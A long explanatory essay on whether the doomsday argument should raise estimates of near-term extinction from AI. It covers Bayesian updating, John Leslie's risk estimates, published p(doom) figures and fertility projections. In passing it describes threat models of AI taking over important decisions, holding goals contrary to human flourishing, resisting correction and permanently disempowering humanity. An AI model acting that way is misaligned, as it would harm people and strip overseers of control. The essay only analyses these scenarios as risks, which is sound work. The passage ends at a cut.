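# Whether the doomsday argument should raise estimates of near-term extinction from AI

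## The doomsday argument and the AI risk estimates it might revise

The doomsday argument is a probabilistic argument about how long humanity will last. It holds that our place in the order of human births makes futures with few people in total more probable than other evidence suggests. If many trillions of people are going to live, everyone alive today is among the very earliest, whereas if humanity dies out within a few centuries, we come somewhere past the middle, which seems much less unusual. The physicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie set it out clearly in print in 1989, and several other people found it independently.

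Suppose someone who has read widely about artificial intelligence estimates a 10% chance that it drives humanity extinct. A friend who accepts the doomsday argument objects that this estimate ignores the person's *birth rank*, their position in the sequence of all humans ever born, which is somewhat above 100 billion for people alive now. The friend says that taking it into account should make the estimate much higher. Whether the friend is right depends on how the argument works and, less obviously, on what the 10% was a probability of.

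### From urns to people

Nick Bostrom (2002) carefully laid out the reasoning in *The Doomsday Argument*, though he thinks it fails. One of his examples has two urns that look alike. One holds balls numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. A fair coin decides which urn to use. Someone draws a ball from it at random and gets number 7.

Before the draw, each urn has a *prior probability* of one half of being the small one. The draw is evidence, and its force depends on how probable each hypothesis made it. That quantity is the *likelihood*: the chance of drawing number 7 is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into a *posterior probability*, the one to hold after seeing the evidence. It is easiest to use with *odds*, the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival:

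posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood on one hypothesis ÷ likelihood on its rival)

The prior odds are 1 to 1, and the draw is 100,000 times as likely from the small urn (one in ten) as from the large one (one in a million). The posterior odds are therefore 100,000 to 1 that the ball came from the small urn, a probability of 99.999%. Few people would dispute this, though Bostrom invents a character, Mr. Simpson, who still insists that the odds are fifty-fifty.

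The doomsday argument applies the urn reasoning to whole human histories, with a person's birth rank in place of the number on the ball. The standard example has only two possible futures. In *early doom*, 200 billion humans will have lived in total, and in *late doom*, 200 trillion. If the ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids, technology and so on gives early doom a probability of 5% and late doom 95%, the odds are 1 to 19. The chance of having any particular birth rank is 1 in 200 billion under early doom and 1 in 200 trillion under late doom, which is a thousand times smaller. Taking birth rank into account therefore changes the odds from 1 to 19 to 1,000 to 19, and raises the probability of early doom from 5% to about 98%.

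The factor of 1,000 is the *population ratio*, the total number of humans under late doom divided by the total under early doom. The *doomsday shift* is the multiplication of the odds of early doom by this ratio. It revises a starting estimate and does not by itself predict early doom. Someone who began at one in a million for early doom would end at about one in a thousand, and could go on planning for a long future.

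The version that the astrophysicist Richard Gott published in 1993 does not use a prior, or starting estimate. Gott assumes that we observe a thing at a random moment of its existence, and infers with 95% confidence that its future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For humanity, he measures this in births. Bostrom objects that a conspirator in a plot to blow up Stonehenge, who knows that the explosives are in the truck, would be foolish to estimate the monument's future from its age. An estimate has to take account of what we know about the particular case, and Leslie's version does this through the prior. Leslie's version is therefore the one to use with someone who already has a *risk-specific estimate*, a probability of extinction reached by studying a hazard such as AI without reasoning from birth rank.

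Bostrom put the birth rank of people living at the start of this century near 60 billion, which now looks much too low. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates about 117 billion births up to 2022, and its projection of about 135 million births a year puts the total between 117 and 118 billion today. The estimate is uncertain because demographers have no data for more than 99% of the human past, and nearly half of the estimated births fall before the year 1. The Bureau suspects that it may have counted too few, and Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* considers the figure far too small. *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) tried to reproduce the Bureau's calculation but could not, and it questioned the Bureau's assumption that pre-industrial lives were so short. Longer lives would mean fewer births for the same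 population, so this correction would lower the total.

The doomsday shift hardly depends on whether 60 billion or 117 billion people have been born so far. Both futures in the standard example include a 60 billionth and a 117 billionth person, and within each future every birth rank is equally probable, so the rank cancels out when the two futures are compared. The count would matter only if it had already passed 200 billion, because that would rule out early doom.

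Early doom in the example leaves room for some 83 billion more births, or about six centuries at the present rate. If AI killed everyone in 2035, the total would stop near 119 billion. The example's early doom is therefore much later than the one many AI researchers fear, but the argument raises the probability of both, since either total is tiny compared with 200 trillion.

The argument treats a person as if drawn at random from an urn, although no such draw took place. Leslie holds that, without evidence to the contrary, one should take one's own position to be fairly typical. Bostrom states this more precisely as the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), the rule that one should reason as if one were a random member of all actual observers of one's kind. If "one's kind" means all humans past, present and future, SSA gives the probabilities of 1 in 200 billion and 1 in 200 trillion, and the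 conclusion follows from these and the priors by arithmetic. Anyone who accepts the priors but rejects the conclusion must therefore dispute SSA or its use here. Some philosophers do so by adopting a rival rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, on which one's existence favours futures with more observers.

The prior is also a little strange. In the urn case there was a moment before the draw, but no adult has ever known all about asteroids and nuclear weapons without knowing which century it was. The 5% has to be what a person *would* believe on all the evidence except birth rank, and Bostrom grants that imagining this ignorance is only an aid to getting one's probabilities straight. People's 10% estimates for AI risk may not fit that description.

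### What a p(doom) is a probability of

People who work on AI risk call such a figure a *p(doom)*, meaning a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. Here the catastrophe is human extinction unless a source means something wider. There are no past cases to estimate this probability from, so people base it on arguments. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who came to the subject recently and has not made up his mind, describes these arguments as layered in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). The bottom layer contains the objections that occur to everyone immediately, such as one he used to make himself, that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. The standard rejoinders come next, followed by the rejoinders to those.

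Two economists have tried to write the structure down. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities. The chance that AI able to outperform humans at every economically valuable task arrives within some period is p₁. Given its arrival, p₂ is the chance that it takes over the decisions that matter. Given a takeover, p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing. The last, p₄, covers an AI whose goals are good at first but which nobody can correct when they later turn out wrong. Doom follows from bad goals at the start or from good ones that go bad:

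p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every term is one half, the result is about 19%. If arrival is certain, takeover and misalignment are each 30%, and p₄ is one half, the result is about 20%. Two people can therefore have the same p(doom) but disagree about nearly all of its components. The economists chose these values as illustrations because they know of no study that has asked experts to estimate the components.

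The arguments about capabilities bear mostly on p₁ and p₂. Those about alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals compatible with ours, bear on p₃ and p₄. Designers may specify the wrong goal, training may instil a different one, and after a takeover there is no second attempt. Competition makes several of the terms worse, because a firm that waits for slow human judgement falls behind one that does not, and a race leaves less time for safety work. Research, regulation or a halt to development could lower the risk. Experts weigh these things very differently, and Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found them divided between seeing AI as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. None of these considerations includes birth rank, and the friend's objection starts from that omission.

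In a September 2026 post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. He called the risk from existing models low, as GDN Online reported, but was worried about later systems that might improve themselves.

A month later Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a much higher number in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Irving put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. The essay describes the next two to ten years as the period in which our actions will determine the outcome, which is not quite a prediction that extinction would happen within that time. Irving does not claim that the estimate is precise.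 It reflects several basic disagreements about AI that Irving does not expect anyone to settle in time.

Some other estimates are conditional. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman 2026), which considers the fear of extinction exaggerated, cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Comparing that with Hubinger's figure would require knowing how likely Williams thinks regulation or a slowdown is. Other estimates concern different events. Fortune (2026) set the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction within three decades beside the 25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives to things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that anyone dies. Growiec and Prettner's table lists Hinton at 50%.

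Forecasting platforms state their questions more exactly, and their numbers are lower. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a mean of about 5% for human extinction "or almost extinction" by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Including "almost extinction" matters, because the forecast on the site's question about extinction alone, jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), was 1% in October 2025. At about the same time, the forecast was 2% on both lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024) and will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), which covers the five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human ability in all areas. The 2% on lbiii's question is hard to reconcile with the 1% for extinction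 from any cause, although far fewer people had answered lbiii's question. All such forecasts may also be too low, because a forecaster who wrongly predicts survival would not be alive to lose points for it.

The difference between extinction and other existential catastrophes matters more for the doomsday argument than for most purposes, because the argument counts only births. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), like many writers on the subject, includes among existential risks a future in which AI permanently disempowers humanity but people survive. If those people went on having children for a million years, the doomsday argument would count this as late doom, however bad their lives were. Near-extinction raises the same difficulty. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) sets its threshold at the loss of 95% of the population, which today would leave about 400 million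 people, more than the Population Reference Bureau's estimate for the whole world in the year 1. Forecasters on the site gave only a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years of a fall below that level.

The total number of humans ever born could be small without a catastrophe. Bostrom notes that if the population shrank drastically or people came to live much longer, a modest number of future births could be spread over millions of years. Where early doom does mean extinction, a pandemic or a nuclear war could cause it, as could AI. Birth rank alone does not distinguish between these causes, so a higher probability of early doom does not by itself justify raising the probability of extinction from AI by the same amount.

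### Three answers to the friend

The person with the 10% estimate could raise it greatly, as the friend recommends. They would treat the 10% as a prior for early doom and apply the whole doomsday shift, which makes extinction close to certain if the population ratio is 1,000. This requires SSA, an estimate made without using birth rank, and a reason to think that evidence about AI belongs in the prior and doesn't weaken the shift.

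Someone less sure of those requirements might raise the estimate somewhat. They could give the argument a modest chance of being sound, or apply it to only part of the estimate, such as the uncertainty about how dangerous AI is. The size of the increase would depend on how the doubt enters the calculation, and with a factor of 1,000, even a small concession can raise the estimate a lot.

The person could also leave the 10% unchanged because SSA is the wrong rule, because the estimate already accounts for our place in history and must not count it twice, or because good evidence about a particular hazard determines its probability regardless of birth rank. Only the first reason requires rejecting SSA.

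## How John Leslie joined the argument to concrete dangers

Leslie asked himself the friend's question, applied to extinction from any cause. He first surveyed the things that might kill everyone, then guessed their combined risk, and then took birth rank into account. Bayes' rule gives the same result whichever evidence comes first, but because Leslie published his estimates from before and after the last step, anyone can work out how much the argument changed them.

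In February 1996, a month before his book *The End of the World* appeared, Leslie (1996) wrote in *The end is nigh* that he had first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at only about 5%. After considering the dangers in light of the doomsday argument, he raised it to 40%.

### The hazards behind the 5%

Leslie called the 5% a "guesstimate", though one with reasons behind it. He began with nuclear war. The bombs remained after the Soviet Union collapsed, and he thought the danger of an accidental war might be higher than ever. In biological warfare, gene splicing could produce new diseases for release as aerosols, and an aggressor might vaccinate its own people only for the vaccine to fail.

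Among pollutants, Leslie worried most about gases that attack the ozone layer, because the extra ultraviolet light could harm the ocean's phytoplankton, on which much other life depends. He also feared runaway warming, in which a hotter planet releases methane from land and seabed and the methane heats the planet further. He pointed out that myxomatosis killed all but two in every thousand infected rabbits when it first reached Australia, and asked whether a similar disease might soon hit humans.

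Some of the dangers Leslie discussed were much stranger. A particle accelerator might produce a lump of quark matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself. The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays would already have set off such a disaster if it were possible. Leslie answered that the rays would make only minuscule lumps high in the atmosphere, which might decay before they met enough ordinary matter to grow. An accelerator might also push space into a lower energy state, creating a bubble that expands at nearly the speed of light and destroys the galaxy. He thought "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves without limit, was probably two or three centuries away.

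The book has a longer list, which Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer at Stanford, set out in his review *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996). The list includes volcanic eruptions, attack by extraterrestrials and an unwillingness to rear children. "Something-we-know-not-what" appears among both the natural and the man-made disasters. Another category is risks from philosophy. Leslie thought that ethical theories on which extinction is no tragedy might help to bring it about, though in the article he added the proviso "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers".

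The book gives a lower total risk than the article's 40%. Bracewell quotes Leslie as inclined to put the chance of surviving the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which makes the risk of extinction about 30%. An essay by Bostrom on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies likewise gives Leslie's figure as more than 30%. A difference of ten percentage points hardly matters in a guess of this kind, but the two figures should be kept separate. The article is the better guide to the size of the shift because it gives a starting estimate for its 40%, whereas Bracewell reports none for the 30%.

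### Computers

Leslie thought that computers posed the main near-term threat, for three reasons. They controlled nuclear weapons to a degree that governments kept secret. They ran increasingly important information systems, which might break down catastrophically. And they might replace humans. People working on artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century, and several suggested that it might then be good if computers replaced everyone, since computers could be happier, longer-lived and smarter. At least one expert had announced that he was working towards this, and Leslie added that the computers "might soon be working towards it themselves".

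Only the third reason closely resembles what people now have in mind when they give a p(doom), and even there Leslie's emphasis was different. In his account, the danger starts with people who want machines to replace humans. Those who estimate p(doom) today give more weight to machines whose goals nobody intended.

Leslie suspected that bad philosophy lay behind the enthusiasm. He wrote that it was "far from clear" that computers would ever be truly conscious, however smart they became. Without consciousness, in his view, they would not have lives worth living, and a galaxy full of them would be worth nothing to anyone.

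Machine successors also raise a problem for the doomsday argument itself, because if they counted as human, a future in which they replaced us could contain trillions of "people" and would be a case of late doom. Leslie replied in the book that human thought was unlikely to be moved into machines over the next few centuries in a way that led people to call the machines human. Bostrom objected in *The Doomsday Argument* that many who had thought seriously about the matter expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. That objection does not quite answer Leslie, because a machine could think as well as a person without anybody calling it human.

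Leslie's second reply works better. He argued that we may count whichever beings we are interested in, as long as the starting estimate is about the same beings. Someone asking whether humans with roughly our kind of intelligence will survive can leave the machines out, and replacement by machines then counts as early doom.

Leslie did not publish a separate figure for computers in the article, so his 40% contains no estimate of extinction from AI. As a hypothetical example, if computers had accounted for one of his original five percentage points, they would account for about eight of the forty, since the doomsday argument raises the probability of every cause of early doom in the same proportion.

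### Why he stopped at 40%

Leslie's increase from 5% to 40% raises the odds from 1:19 to 2:3, a factor of about 12.7. In the standard example, the factor is 1,000.

The figures in his own article could produce a shift at least that large. If humanity died out during the next century, he wrote, roughly one in ten of all humans would have been alive at the same time as his readers. If it survived for many more centuries, the proportion might be one in 10,000, and if it colonised the galaxy, fewer than one in ten million. On these figures, the total number of humans would be 1,000 times larger in the second case than in the first, and more than a million times larger in the third.

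Leslie made calculations of this sort in the book. According to Northcott's *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*, he showed how a 1% probability of early doom could become 50% or even 99%. The first change multiplies the odds by 99 and the second by about 9,800. The move from 5% to 40% is much smaller, multiplying them by about 13.

Part of the explanation might be that "survives five centuries" covers many different futures, including some in which humanity dies out in the sixth. If early doom means a total of 200 billion humans, a population ratio of 12.7 implies about 2.5 trillion in the long future, which would take some 18,000 years at the present birth rate. Someone who expected humanity to last about that long once it was past the danger could apply the whole doomsday shift and arrive at 40%. But Leslie hoped for a longer future than that. Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* quotes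 him as calling the next century and a half "a period of grave danger", after which humanity would have an excellent chance of surviving for "very many further millennia". He also took the colonisation of the galaxy seriously, and the longer the alternative future, the larger the shift ought to be.

Leslie did not explain in the article why he stopped where he did. A likely reason, found in his academic work, is that he thought the argument was weaker if the future is not yet determined. In a 1993 reply, quoted in Franceschi's *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument* (2009), he mentioned a "potentially much stronger objection" than the one he was answering, namely that the number of humans who will ever have lived "has not yet been firmly settled because the world ...".

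Franceschi's version of the urn example shows the difficulty. In the ordinary version, a coin toss decides whether an urn holds 10 balls or 1,000 before anyone draws, and drawing ball number 5 strongly favours the smaller number. In Franceschi's version, the urn holds 10 balls at the time of the draw whichever way the coin fell, and someone adds another 990 later if it fell heads. The chance of drawing number 5 is then one in ten on both hypotheses, so the draw is no evidence about how many balls the urn will finally contain.

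If the world is deterministic, the total number of humans is already fixed, even though nobody knows it, and the first urn is the better model. If the total depends on events that could still go either way, the second is closer. Franceschi sees no objective ground for choosing between the models and gives each a probability of one half. In the standard example, the second urn leaves the probability of early doom at 5% and the first raises it to 98%, so an even split gives about 52%. Leslie's 40% would correspond to a weight of about 38% on the first urn. He may not have reasoned this way, but substantial doubt about determinism is enough to produce a figure like his.

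Leslie thought that some of the shift remained even with indeterminism. Northcott notes that the book still commits him to some increase in the probability of doom in an indeterministic world. Leslie's later papers gave more prominence to the concession that indeterminism weakens the argument. In the summary of *Risking human extinction* (Leslie 1999), he described people who accept the argument "in a weakened form" because the world is probably indeterministic. They would re-estimate the threats, including computers replacing humans entirely, and become more reluctant to expect a very long future. Humans might still "have a good chance" of surviving the next five centuries.

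In *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument*, Leslie (2008) went further, conceding that the argument may not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion if the world is non-deterministic. In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, Leslie (2010) called the application of the principle controversial. He still thought it safe to conclude that humanity's chances of colonising the galaxy "cannot be high", and he took this as a reason to work at raising them.

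That conclusion is much weaker than a 40% risk within five centuries, because humanity could fail to colonise the galaxy and still live on Earth for a very long time. Anyone who cites Leslie to support a large increase in estimates of near-term extinction has to rely on what he wrote in 1996, without the qualifications he later stressed.

### What the reviewers objected to

Bracewell objected to the starting estimate. Leslie had discussed the hazards one by one but declined to combine their probabilities, arguing that the total risk "cannot possibly exceed 100 per cent". Bracewell replied that actuaries combine risks of death all the time. They multiply the chances of surviving each one, so the combined risk never exceeds 100%. Three independent risks of 40% add up to an impossible 120%, but multiplying the survival chances (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives a 22% chance of escaping all three.

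Bracewell also wanted an expected survival time. If the annual risk is constant, Leslie's 5% risk of extinction over five centuries is about 1 in 10,000 a year, which gives humanity an average of about 9,700 more years. His 40% risk over the same period is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which lowers the average to 980 years.

Leslie could answer that his hazards were not independent, since warming, ozone loss and pollution might together cause one environmental collapse. Nobody had a probability to multiply for several of them, and a constant annual risk would contradict his belief that the danger is concentrated in the next 150 years. These replies are fair, but the final figure still depends on a guessed starting probability. If Leslie had started from 1% and multiplied the odds by the same 12.7, he would have reached 11%, and from 10% he would have reached 58%.

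Reilly (1998), in *The Long View*, found the book "a bit of a mess" and complained that Leslie listed scenarios with little attention to order or plausibility. Reilly understood the argument as a way of recalculating particular risks, so that dangers we might dismiss at 1% or 2% become much more menacing. The complaint about plausibility therefore matters, because the argument raises badly founded estimates as well as good ones. Reilly considered one of the dangers, that an accelerator could destroy space, plainly imaginary.

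Lubbock, a more sympathetic reviewer, listed AIDS, Ebola, germ warfare, the ozone hole and asteroids in *The Odds on Doomsday* as reasons not to dismiss Leslie's reasoning as abstract mathematics. But those dangers belong in the starting estimate of extinction risk. They would be just as alarming if the doomsday argument were worthless, so they don't show that birth rank is evidence.

Northcott reports that other reviewers asked how an abstract argument about probability could influence concrete causal processes. Leslie's argument doesn't require such influence, because he claimed only that birth rank is evidence. Similarly, someone who sees raised umbrellas through a window should think rain more likely, even though umbrellas don't cause rain.

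The philosopher Mark Greenberg rejected the argument in a review in the London Review of Books, calling it a case study in "probabilistic illusion". He accepted Bayes' rule and the urn example, but argued that drawing a low number favours the smaller urn only under two conditions, and that human births satisfy neither.

One assumption is that the draw is random. If balls 11 to 100 are so heavy that they always sink out of reach, drawing ball 3 is no evidence about whether they are there. Nobody has picked a reader of Leslie's book by a method that gave future people an equal chance of being picked.

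Greenberg's other condition is that the ball drawn must be one that even the small urn was certain to contain. If the small urn instead holds ten balls picked at random from those numbered 1 to 100, ball 3 has only a one in ten chance of being in it. This exactly cancels the ball's higher chance of being drawn if it is there. Greenberg argued that the two conditions conflict in the human case. If you could have had any birth rank among trillions, you might well not have existed in a shorter history. If you were bound to be among the first 100 billion, you could not have been born late, and your rank is equally probable whether human history is short or long.

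Leslie used an example to answer the objection that this kind of reasoning requires a random draw, and Bostrom quotes it in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*. Three people receive emeralds in one century, and five thousand others receive them in a later one. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are in. Leslie says you should bet on the later one, because if everyone with an emerald did so, five thousand would win and three would lose. The bet is clearly sensible even though nobody selected you at random.

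Leslie answered the objection that we already know which century we are in with the case of an amnesiac in an isolation chamber, which Bostrom (1996) discusses in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*. An amnesiac who learned that their birth rank was above 200 billion could rule out early doom. Learning that it was lower must therefore raise the probability of early doom, since otherwise learning the rank could only ever lower the estimate. Bostrom added that it makes no difference when we learned our birth rank, so long as our estimate takes full account of it. Greenberg thought that experts' estimates already do, because they start from the present, and anyone alive now is certain to exist at that point whether doom comes early or late.

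Leslie and Greenberg could not agree even on what to compare when they discussed the conflict between the two conditions. When Greenberg pressed him in a public exchange, Leslie insisted that only the actual course of history matters, and that you certainly exist in it. He took the same line on a puzzle that Bostrom describes, in which a coin toss creates ten people on heads and one on tails. Leslie held that finding yourself alive gives you no reason to favour heads, because merely possible people never find themselves anywhere. Greenberg answered that without the other possible histories there is nothing to compare, and that to call it unlikely that we are early is just to assert that few people will come after us.

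Greenberg is right that the urn example does not settle this by itself. Leslie also needs a rule such as SSA to supply the probabilities, and the emerald example is his best argument for one. But in that example a plan fixes both groups from the start. If whether the five thousand received emeralds depended on a die that nobody had yet thrown, betting on the later century would be less obviously sensible. By Leslie's own account, the real future is probably more like this second case.

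## Calculating what the argument would do to an AI extinction estimate

Leslie's 40% combined a calculation with a doubt about whether the calculation was right. To see how the friend's objection would change a 10% estimate, we can set that doubt aside at first and assume that SSA is the correct rule, that the number of future people is as settled as the number of balls in an urn, and that the 10% can serve as a prior. The last assumption needs checking separately. The rest is arithmetic, and the main difficulty is choosing the numbers.

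### The calculation

The person lists the possible futures and writes down two numbers for each: its probability on the ordinary evidence, and how many humans would ever live in it. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) sets out the likelihood of our birth rank in general form. It is 1/N for a future with N people in total, as long as N is at least as large as the rank, and zero otherwise. So the person divides each future's probability by its total population and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If future i has starting probability qᵢ and total population Nᵢ, then

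new probability of future i = (qᵢ ÷ Nᵢ) ÷ (q₁ ÷ N₁ + q₂ ÷ N₂ + …)

where the sum runs over all the futures on the list. *The Noonday Argument* traces the effect to a Bayesian form of Occam's razor. A hypothesis that allows many possible birth ranks has to spread its probability thinly over them, so it gets less credit when any one of them turns up.

When there are only two futures, this reduces to the odds calculation that took early doom from 5% to 98% in the standard example. For any starting estimate p and population ratio R,

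new probability = pR ÷ (pR + 1 − p)

The table applies this calculation to four starting estimates. The ratio of 1,000 comes from the standard example, and the ratio of 10 compares 200 billion people with 2 trillion.

| Starting estimate of early doom | After a ratio of 10 | After a ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 5% | 34% | 98% |
| 10% | 53% | 99% |

At the higher ratio, estimates that started far apart end up close together. Someone who starts from the 1% that Metaculus forecasters gave for extinction by 2100 ends at 91%, while someone who starts from Irving's 50% ends at 99.9%. The odds they give for extinction still differ by a factor of 99, but they now disagree about whether humanity's chance of a long future is 9% or 0.1%.

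### Dividing the result among hazards

The table gives the probability of early doom from any cause. Suppose the person's 10% consists of 8% for AI and 2% for other causes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and the remaining 90% is for late doom. Multiplying the two early-doom probabilities by 1,000 and leaving the late-doom probability unchanged gives weights of 80, 20 and 0.9. Rescaled to sum to 100%, these become about 79% for extinction from AI, 20% for extinction from other causes and 1% for late doom.

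AI accounts for four fifths of the danger both before and after the doomsday argument is applied. If the person had thought pandemics four times as dangerous as AI, the argument would have preserved that ranking too. Finding out which hazard is worst therefore requires studying the hazards themselves.

Applying the shift to AI extinction alone is an easy mistake to make. It treats every other outcome as late doom, when some of those outcomes are early doom from other causes. The odds of AI extinction are 8 to 92, and multiplying them by 1,000 gives a probability of almost 99%. The same procedure raises the 2% for other causes to 95%, and the two results can't both be right because they add up to far more than 100%.

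AI's constant four-fifths share of the danger also depends on both kinds of extinction happening after the same total number of births. If AI would end human history at 119 billion births and the other hazards at 200 billion, the general formula raises AI's share from 80% to 87%. Matching the totals to dates shows that the argument only slightly raises the probability of earlier disasters relative to later ones.

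### What it implies about dates

At 130 million births a year, slightly fewer than now, about 119 billion humans will ever have been born if extinction comes in 2036, and about 131 billion if it comes in 2126. The second total is only a tenth larger. Someone who considered the two dates equally probable would therefore move from 50:50 to about 52:48 in favour of the earlier one. If annual births fall over the century, the totals will be closer and the shift smaller.

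Extinction in 2036 would mean that something like the present AI safety methods had failed, whereas extinction in 2126 would leave several generations to improve them. One good piece of evidence about how fast AI is advancing could easily change the odds between the two dates by more than a tenth.

The argument can still greatly raise the probability of extinction in 2036. Suppose the person gives 5% to each of the two dates and 90% to late doom. The formula changes these to about 52% for 2036, 47% for the later date and 0.6% for late doom. The chance of extinction in 2036 has risen tenfold, but nearly all the increase comes from late doom, and the later date has gained almost as much. The friend can truthfully say that near-term extinction has become far more probable, but it would be wrong to conclude that the argument picks out the near term.

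*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) converts the forecast from birth rank into a yearly risk of extinction. It takes our rank to be about 100 billion, allowing for an error of a factor of three, and assumes that annual births stay constant. The resulting risk is about 0.2% a year over this century, or roughly 2% in a decade, which is modest next to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for AI alone. The forecast is less reliable further ahead because the birth rate could change. This matters because a falling birth rate could keep the total number of humans small without any disaster.

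### Small totals without a catastrophe

In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick judge that humanity is now probably below replacement fertility, the number of children per woman that keeps a population constant. This would be the first time in history. The population will keep growing for a while because so many people are still young. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that the economists project a peak in 2056. The United Nations' central projection is a peak of just under 10.3 billion people in 2084, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024).

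Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, calculated what would happen if fertility never recovered. In their main illustration, the world converges after 2100 on 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020. About 26 billion more people would ever be born, keeping the total number of people ever born below 150 billion. That is well within early doom, although the cause would be low fertility rather than unusual deaths.

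The result hardly depends on the exact fertility rate. *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) estimates 20 or 30 billion future births whether the world settled at South America's rate of 1.8 or South Korea's rate of about 1.0. Each generation would be smaller than the last, so most of the births would happen within a few centuries.

Both works cite Raftery and Ševčíková's estimate of a 90% chance that global fertility will still be below replacement in 2300. Geruso and Spears know of no country where fertility fell to a low level and then permanently recovered enough to prevent population decline. But they also call it somewhat silly to extrapolate the decline down to the last couple. They worry that a population of a few million could succumb to a disaster that billions would survive.

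*Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) is less cautious. It extends the recent five-year fall in the number of small children per adult of roughly childbearing age, and finds that humanity would be extinct by 2394. Five years is a very short trend to extrapolate over nearly 370 years. Spears and colleagues project that a world with East Asia's present fertility of 1.2 children per woman would still have 500 million people in 2380.

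Humanity would also escape early doom surprisingly quickly if fertility recovered. Spears and colleagues find that if fertility began returning to replacement in 2175, the population could settle at between 2 and 4 billion. With 3 billion people and their assumed life expectancy of 100 years, there would be about 30 million births a year, and the total number of people ever born would pass 200 billion within roughly two thousand years. Slow decline therefore produces early doom only if it continues until very few people are left.

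Even a moderate probability of permanent population decline makes a large difference to the AI estimate. Suppose the person gives 10% to extinction from AI, 45% to permanent population decline and 45% to late doom, and treats each of the first two as early doom with 200 billion people in total. After the shift, the probability of AI extinction rises from 10% to 18%, whereas in the table it rose from 10% to 99%. Permanent decline rises to 82%, and late doom falls to less than 0.1%.

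If all the early-doom futures have about the same total number of people, no population ratio, however large, can raise the probability of AI extinction above AI's share of those futures. Here, that share is 10 out of 55, or 18%. In the example with 8% for AI and 2% for other causes, it is 80%. The probability of AI extinction can reach the table's 99% only if practically every other future is long.

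Other peaceful ways for the total number of humans to stay small would have the same effect. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom includes the possibility that people change themselves so much that their descendants belong to a different category of observer. Human births would then stop without anyone dying early. He recommends stating the argument's conclusion as a list of such alternatives instead of saying that doom will probably strike soon.

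### AI catastrophes that leave many observers

Conversely, an AI catastrophe need not lead to a small number of people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that a takeover by AIs with goals contrary to ours would probably kill a large fraction of people but is unlikely to cause literal extinction. It describes itself as low-effort and very speculative, but the distinction between mass death and extinction has a big effect on the calculation.

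Suppose someone has a p(doom) of 10% in the wide sense, with 2% for extinction and 8% for a takeover after which humans survive in large numbers but never regain control. The remaining 90% is for a long future under human control. If both long futures contain 200 trillion people, the argument multiplies only the 2% by 1,000. Extinction rises to about 95%, while permanent disempowerment falls from 8% to 0.4% and a long future under human control falls to about 4%.

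Multiplying the odds of the whole 10% would have put the chance of disempowerment at 79%, although the argument makes that outcome much less probable. Anyone using a p(doom) in this calculation therefore has to know how much of it refers to extinction.

Redwood's readers might also find it hard to accept how the example changes the person's view of an AI takeover. The person initially thought that a takeover had a one in five chance of killing everyone, and ends up almost certain that it would, despite learning nothing about what such an AI would want or how it would treat people. The shift has made extinction more probable relative to every outcome with many survivors, including outcomes that the person considered likelier for good reasons.

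The doomsday argument would raise the probability of disempowerment with few survivors, much as it would for extinction. If an AI kept ten million people alive with a life expectancy of 80 years, there would be about 125,000 births a year, and the total number of people ever born would take more than 600,000 years to reach 200 billion. Under the argument, most of that captivity would therefore be hard to distinguish from extinction in the next few centuries.

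Conscious AI successors raise the same problem if they count as observers. Leslie allowed people to leave machines out of the count, but *Will an AGI ASI adopt the doomsday argument* includes them in one of its scenarios. Suppose that half of the earlier 8% for AI extinction leads to successors who bring the total number of observers to 200 trillion. That 4% now counts as late doom. After the shift, AI extinction without such successors has a probability of 66%, extinction from other causes 33%, a long future for humans about 1.5%, and replacement by conscious machines less than 0.1%. Counting the machines as observers has lowered AI's share of the danger to humans from four fifths to two thirds.

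### How large the long future is

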